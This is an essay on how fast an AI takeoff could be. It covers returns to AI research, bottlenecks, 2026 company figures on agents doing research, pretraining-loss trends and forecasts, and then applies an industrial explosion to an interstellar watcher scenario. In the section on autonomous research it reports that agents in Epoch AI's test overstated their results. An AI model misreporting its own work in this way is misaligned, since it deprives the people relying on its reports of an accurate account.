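Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. That system would already be valuable, so companies would use it, and the economy would be changing fast by the time the better one arrived. A sudden jump would require developers to have overlooked something important and cheap, which he thinks is unlikely when many capable people are competing to find such things.

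Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team started the first one in Chicago in 1942 by drawing out control rods a little at a time. At each step the reaction rose and then levelled off, until one more small movement meant that each neutron produced slightly more than one successor on average, and the reaction began to grow by itself. Similarly, small improvements in AI might have modest effects until r passed 1. Yudkowsky also draws a comparison with human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, our close relatives, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. A chimpanzee-like species would not have had an economy slightly smaller than ours as a warning of what was coming.

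Christiano replies that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not technology, so the ability to do science could appear late and quickly as a side effect. AI companies, by contrast, choose their systems for being useful and test them constantly. This is a good reply about the economy, since any skill that people will pay for should show up in what they buy. It is weaker for a system used only inside a company's laboratories, because outsiders may see neither the system nor its effects.

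Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions on which they clearly disagreed, but in 2021 they compared forecasts of whether an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and it is evidence about how fast AI improves rather than whether it improves in sudden jumps.

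### Estimates of r

If r is well above 1, AI research could accelerate by itself once machines do all of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance was halving about every six months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the value that would apply when AI takes over the research. They started with a figure from the research group Epoch AI for computer vision (software that recognizes images) and adjusted it step by step.

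| Consideration | Estimate of r after adjusting for it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever-larger computers to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

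The final figure is close to 1, and several of the adjustments are guesses that could easily move it to the other side of 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, obtained central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. They think the data are weak and laboratories should run experiments to measure returns directly. Chan and colleagues add that all such estimates may be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover and may have produced some of the progress credited to researchers.

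Using the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. They use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Most economists assume that it less than doubles the pace. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3 and the same r and starting pace, the tenfold speed-up would take about six years.

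The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two factors that r combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values below 1. An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations.

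Davidson and Houlden also estimated how large an explosion would be. They assume that AI replaces each researcher with thirty equally able systems that think thirty times as fast, which would speed up software research by a factor of 2 to 32. They then assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling, where it would be between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times as efficient as when AI replaced the researchers. With their median estimates, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

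Their simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. Three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase in the effective computing power behind AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the distance to the ceiling is especially uncertain. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would improve software more than tenfold.

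### Bottlenecks

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of computers stays the same, each researcher can run only a hundredth as many experiments. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Let L be research labour and C computing power, both equal to 1 at the start. Davidson and Houlden's main assumption amounts to

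R = √(L·C)

so a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold, and more labour always helps. But if labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, research effort might follow

R = 2/(1/L + 1/C)

The same hundredfold increase in researchers then barely doubles it, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it, so there would be no explosion without more computers.

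There is little evidence on whether a software explosion is possible. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, who found that it would be impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but might be possible if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but increase the size of the training runs that experiments must imitate in the same proportion.

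Some research tasks may also resist automation. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people still have to do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only ten times as fast. Thorstad gives this arithmetic for algorithms, and it applies to research as well. Tadepalli's model gives a higher limit of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times the output of human researchers alone, where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on another. When σ is zero, there is no making up, and the limit for nine-tenths automation is ten. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 it is about 370. People would move to the remaining tasks, so each one would get ten times as much attention, and plentiful work on the automated tasks would partly make up for the rest.

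In either case, the ceiling rises each time AI learns another task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields produced infinite growth within six years. The simulation included an economic loop in which higher output paid for more research. In a review of the literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek found that economic growth would rise sharply if machines could do all production, including making more machines. They were less sure that automating research alone would have this effect.

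Training also takes time, and the largest runs now last three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training, halving its length each time the pace of progress doubles. Including retraining barely changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, which was 57% with it and 56% without it. The result assumes that developers can keep shortening the runs, which Ord doubts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit on acceleration. It finds that a group of companies that share their improvements can pass the threshold for self-sustaining growth even if none of them could do so alone.

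Hardware could help if software alone falls short. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that better software alone could sustain an acceleration, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware feedback loops are slower because they depend on factories.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach human-level intelligence. He doubts that it will then keep improving itself at an exponential or faster rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered only a few suggestive arguments.

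The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent machine. He cited Turing, whose ability, somewhat greater than the average person's, led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is not evidence that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He criticizes Bostrom on much the same grounds, because Bostrom describes plausible ways AI might improve quickly but does not show that the improvement would last.

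Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. To keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, the industry needed eighteen times as much research effort by the end. This is a real cost, but it does not settle the matter. In those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly five. Ideas can become much harder to find and still leave r well above 1. (The research effort in this example includes spending on equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.)

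Another objection is that more computing power may not bring a proportional increase in intelligence. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

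Ord's discussion of measurement suggests a reply to Thorstad's argument from performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating a given opponent. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which weakens Thorstad's argument. It also weakens any claim that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent, unless someone explains what that would mean. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by measuring software by its usefulness for research.

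In the comments on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader pointed out that standard growth models already assume that ideas get harder to find, and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace human labour. Someone replied in the paper's defence that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to ask for a strong argument on the other side. Another commenter objected that the bottleneck argument would also have wrongly predicted that no machine could become superhuman at chess. But chess is a single well-defined task, while AI research consists of many tasks.

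The models written since 2024 answer part of Thorstad's challenge by replacing examples like Turing with measured growth rates. But the measurements cover only about a decade, and Thorstad's point about Chalmers still applies, since high returns now do not show that returns will stay high. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by making r fall as software improves, though they had to guess how fast.

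The same commenter who raised chess asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would persuade Thorstad. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that it would help to measure how fast the efficiency of the best AI systems is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Knowing the real rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion is possible, but existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

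## What does the evidence say about the speed of AI takeoff?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a measurable share of the research at the companies that build them, and OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing figures on it. These figures show that AI speeds up research. They are less clear on whether faster research leads to further speedups, because that would require the pace to keep rising, and most of the measurements cover about a year.

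### What agents do at the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organization worked. Before June, agents worked less than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026), the median was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day.

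Spending and hours are inputs, so OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed. For the September post, an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions for evidence of how each task had turned out and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. The November post counts tasks that agents completed unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two lengths of task and two kinds of work. The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that successful agents take up none of researchers' time and that people do everything else at their old speed.

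| Task | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 | Speed-up at the October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% | 1.9× |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% | 1.5× |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% | 4.8× |
| Writing code that serves models | – | 25% | 1.3× |

Agents in October succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents can handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Some of the rise may come from the researchers, who choose the tasks and presumably learn what agents are good at.

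The speed-ups are modest because the work that agents fail at still takes time. They are also uneven, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text agents produced in the September data. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before that post needed at least one human intervention.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an independent check would be very useful.

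### How much faster is the research?

Anthropic's figures for its own speed-up range from less than twofold to 45-fold, depending on what it counts. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude was writing more than 80% of it. A securities filing that Infobae reported in October put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity.

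In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

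*My picture of the present in AI* explains how people can honestly report a fourfold speedup from AI while gaining less than twofold. People with AI tools do more of the tasks that AI is good at, including some they could not have done before, so their present work would take perhaps 3 to 20 times as long without AI. A more useful measure is how much faster they would have to work without AI to be as well off as they are with it, which the essay estimates at about 1.6 times. The essay adds that the resulting code is often sloppier and that people understand it less well.

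The growth model from the last section gives a similar speed-up. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, OpenAI's agents would have made its research workforce 4.1 times as large in August. Davidson and Houlden set λ, the exponent for how well researchers work in parallel, to 0.3, and 4.1^0.3 is about 1.5. By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up needs a workforce more than 2,000 times as large. That is possible if millions of copies of a good enough system can run at once, but it would take far more than 3.1 agents per person.

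Computing power also limits the pace. In August, OpenAI restricted its most capable models to more secure research environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on them fell 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than computers to run them on. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

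### Can agents do the research alone?

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is much better than human performance, but on a problem where someone else set the goal and wrote the test.

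A more open problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

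Anthropic also tested judgment. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure could be off by about eight points. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the test can show that models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than the researchers.

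In a harder test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

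Epoch set a high bar, since the agents had to match an idea that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try also fail. I would therefore not read a score of 15% as "15% as good as a researcher".

The overstated write-ups may matter more, because a company that relies on agents' reports has to check them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

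How much a lack of inventiveness slows AI progress depends on where that progress comes from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained very small models with each year's best public recipe and each year's best public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. They cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many data improvements just by trying them and measuring the result. Agents are already good at this. But Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models.

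### The fall in pretraining loss

Models first learn by predicting the next token of a text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score it. Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows, and take the negative logarithm. The average over a whole text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

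loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i, and N is the number of tokens. Lower is better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of 13 of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

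*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluator METR, fits two joined straight lines to these data. The loss fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

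The slow period before the break needs explaining as much as the fast one after it. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the fitted line falls in the three years before the break, and then barely moved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older and unusually large GPT-4.5. So part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

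gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog like that would produce a steep fall without any help from agents. The timing supports gw for the first new models, since people did much of the research behind them before agents could contribute much. It says less about the later ones. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up.

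Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the average loss, and the sample of code is small.

Even a real break in the loss need not mean a break in what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR finds no matching break in such scales. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that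 models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model can gain on benchmarks by thinking longer while its loss stays the same. According to the same article, METR puts the acceleration in the loss at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

### Faster once, or faster and faster?

If agents doubled the pace of research and then got no better at it, a graph of AI ability would become steeper once and then stay straight. In a feedback loop, the line would keep bending upward. The two would look much the same for the first few months, and a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace can look like either.

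AI progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI ability around the time, in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Three of them jumped and then rose two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at the companies separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents. But nobody credits agents for OpenAI's, since they were too weak in 2024, and the two look alike. On this reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and each company has sped up once. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew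 METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that one jump, with the arrival of the large Mythos models, plus a trend 1.63 times as steep afterwards, fits quite well.

The most recent scores look like a second speed-up for OpenAI, which nostalgebraist's account does not predict. In Epoch AI's table for its Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o3 has 147 points in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro has 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 13 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same score, a rise of about 23 points a year since March for both OpenAI and the leading model. Each rate is based on only two scores, which is weak evidence, and scores can differ by a point or two between versions of the index (Lorica's figure for o3 is 149).

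The choice of endpoints matters for other measures too. Anthropic says the length of task that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven previously. It gives examples of a four-minute task in March 2024, a 90-minute task a year later, and a 12-hour task a year after that. Taken alone, these examples imply that growth slowed, from a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year to one every four months in the second. They follow one company's models, so they do not refute the wider trend, but they show how easily a few data points can suggest either acceleration or a slowdown.

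### Forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecasts depend heavily on how much of the recent speed-up is a feedback loop.

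OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki thinks that many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. The economist Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

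Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on such questions) and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

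Extending a trend line worked better. METR had projected that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every seven months, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds that four leading models of 2025 reached the projected lengths one to three months early. At that rate of doubling, they could handle tasks 10% to 35% longer than projected.

This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will stall soon, but it is weaker evidence for an explosion. AI can reach a benchmark score early because companies spent more money or found one good method, and neither has to happen again.

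### What the next year could show

The Capabilities Index is one way to tell the cases apart. The table starts at 174 in November 2026 and projects the index along three paths: the trend of about 14 points a year that Epoch measured from September 2024, the recent pace of 23 points a year, and a pace that starts at 23 and doubles every six months, as it might in a feedback loop.

| Path | May 2027 | November 2027 |
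|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 181 | 188 |
| 23 points a year | 186 | 197 |
| 23 points a year, doubling every six months | 191 | 224 |

In May the two faster paths would be only five points apart, the same as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so a single strong release could account for the difference. By November they would be 27 points apart, but models may be too capable for the tests to measure by then. METR already described Mythos Preview, which could work for at least 16 hours on its own, as at the upper end of what it could measure.

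OpenAI's unaided success rates will probably look dramatic even without a loop. If the odds of success keep rising as they did from March to October, the rates for both task lengths in the first table will pass 80% by October 2027. A better sign of a loop would be fast progress where agents are now weak, such as code for serving models or decisions about what to work on. Another would be a repeat of Epoch's experiment, using a method the models have not seen, in which agents got most of the human gain instead of 15%.

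Raschka would like to see pretraining loss plotted against the computing power used in training. The new models should lie on the old curve if bigger training runs explain the fall in loss, and below it if better methods do. Better methods could have come from a backlog or from agents. A backlog runs out, so it could not easily explain a loss that was still falling by 0.156 a year in late 2027.

Anthropic's estimate of its overall research speed is probably the most direct measure of takeoff speed. If it rises a little above two and stays there, AI has raised productivity. If it goes from two to four to eight within a year, and computing power has not grown to match, the feedback loop in AI research is running. Outsiders depend on the companies to publish such numbers promptly. The break in OpenAI's loss dates from February 2026, but the company did not publish the data until late November.

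## Could AI supply the leap the premise needs?

Liu suggests that contact might trigger a technological explosion but gives no other cause. An AI takeoff is one possible cause that people have worked out in some detail. It would not have to follow the human record, because growth would no longer depend on the number of human workers.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe three stages in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In an intelligence explosion, AI improves the software behind AI. The resulting AI researchers then speed up science and engineering in general, which causes a technology explosion. In an industrial explosion, robots build factories that build more robots. The industrial explosion is the main concern for a distant observer, because sending anything heavy from one star to another takes a great deal of energy.

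### A century of progress in a decade

The case for a technology explosion starts by comparing growth rates. The world's research workforce grows about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it did about ten times as much work as the year before. Together, these make AI's research labour grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of the research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate.

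To turn effort into progress, they use the same kind of model as the one for software. In that model, a century of progress in a decade takes a 600-fold rise in research effort. Effort growing at 4% a year rises about fiftyfold in an ordinary century, and the rest of the increase makes up for having a tenth of the time. They raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their cautious scenario, in which training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, still far exceeds this, with a ten-million-fold rise in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Without the allowance for experiments, that would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress, the span that Luo Ji calls an explosion.

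They illustrate the pace by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast, starting in 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes late that year, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

Average progress could be fast even if the technologies a watcher cares about advance slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. But anyone who wants to hit a planet around another star must build and test launchers and shielding that work at a large fraction of the speed of light. Energy and equipment, which depend on industry, are probably bigger obstacles to testing than time, since a projectile at half the speed of light covers the distance from the Sun to Neptune in about eight hours.

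### Why the factories decide it

Better software might let the same computers run a million times as many AI researchers, but accelerating a thousand-tonne projectile to half the speed of light would still take as much energy as the world now supplies in 23 years. With software alone, a target could threaten a watcher only by sending messages. It could send information that harms whoever reads it or, like Luo Ji, threaten to tell someone else where to strike, but both would require somebody to be listening.

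But the energy needed is not that far off. By the earlier estimates, launching the 150-tonne projectile takes a society with about twelve times humanity's present power, or fewer than four doublings. The thousand-tonne one takes nearly 800 times, or fewer than ten doublings. How soon a society could reach these levels depends heavily on how fast production can double once machines do all the work.

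Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast an economy could grow if its human workers were replaced by robots and computer chips, which industry can make like any other product. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made this replacement in US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He then used a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting its own output. He estimated that it could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

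Today's economy cannot do this because new factories need new workers, so most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's result also does not depend on new technology, because two identical factories make about twice as much as one. This makes it more robust than the argument for a software explosion, which fails if r, the returns to research, is below 1. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software.

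Growth would start slowly because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy to get, but humanoid robots need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times present output. At one doubling a year, manufacturers would reach that ceiling in about five years, though Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise.

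Several other things could slow the growth without stopping it. Binder calculates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take nearly two years to double, and one that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That limit would do little to protect a watcher who is in danger at twelvefold growth.

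Growth could also be faster. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder redesigns production for robots using only methods that people already know. Companies without staff need no offices, and machines need not last thirty years in an economy that doubles every few months. Some of the best methods are old. A steel mill of 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern mill, which is a good trade when robot workers are cheap. With such changes, output doubles every four to eight months.

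The physical limit appears to be much higher. A power system cannot grow faster than it repays the energy that went into building it, so

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system with thin panels that last only a year, storage, and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. He estimates that it would generate the energy it took to make in about ten days, which would let it double in about a week at best. After he adds the energy needed to build the factories, and delays in transport, energy supply could double in somewhere between ten days and a month. He is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, so this is a limit on the energy sector and not a forecast for the whole economy.

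### The distances, recalculated

By the growth-rate formula, a target 10 light-years away needs to grow 35% a year to close a thousandfold gap in the twenty years before a near-light-speed weapon could arrive. Doubling every two years is just enough, and doubling every year would close the gap in ten years. At 100 light-years, the response takes two hundred years, so a target that doubled its capability every year could make no progress for the first 190 years and still close the gap in time.

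The table shows how long a target would take to close each gap at a steady pace, and how near the watcher must be to respond in time if it acts as soon as it sees the growth begin. The second row makes the generous assumption that energy use would grow ten times as fast if technology advanced ten times as fast.

| Pace of growth | Growth rate per year | Years to close a gap of 10 | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Farthest a watcher can be and still respond in time (gap of 1,000) |
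|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use since the 1950s | 2.4% | 96 | 289 | 145 light-years |
| Ten times as fast | 24% | 9.6 | 29 | 14 light-years |
| Doubling every two years | 35% | 6.6 | 20 | 10 light-years |
| Doubling every year | 69% | 3.3 | 10 | 5 light-years |
| Doubling every six months | 139% | 1.7 | 5 | 2.5 light-years |
| Doubling every month | 832% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 light-years |

With Binder's slow start, followed by a doubling every year, a thousandfold rise takes about 14 years. A watcher could then wait for the takeoff to begin only if it were within seven light-years. Only Alpha Centauri, Barnard's Star and a pair of brown dwarfs are that close to the Sun, while tens of thousands of stars lie within the old limit of 145 light-years. If a twelvefold rise is enough, it takes less than eight years, and the watcher would have to be within four light-years, which is closer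 than any star is to the Sun. So the premise holds at practically every distance between stars for a target on the verge of an AI takeoff.

The watcher's distance matters again when the target is further from a takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that humans build AI able to do all human work in 2030 and that industry then grows a thousandfold by 2044. If a weapon reaches Earth in 2044 from 10 light-years away, the watcher must have fired it on seeing the Earth of 2024, when AI was already a large industry. From 100 light-years away, the watcher must have fired on seeing the Earth of 1844, the year Samuel Morse sent his first telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore. The distant watcher therefore has to worry about societies that have barely begun to use electricity, while the near one can limit its worry to those with advanced computers.

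Overtaking a watcher that uses its star's whole output is much harder. At 10 light-years, the target would have to double its capability every five and a half months for twenty years. Binder's estimates allow that pace, but the target would run out of room on its planet before it caught up. Solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 300 times humanity's present power, so the target would have to move its industry into space, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. A target 100 light-years away would have two centuries to do so.

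MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be comparatively easy to defend a star system against outside attackers. This would favour the watcher, because the lethal threshold would be higher than a projectile's energy suggests. But a tenfold increase in the threshold gives the watcher only a little over three more years against a target that doubles yearly.

### What a telescope would see

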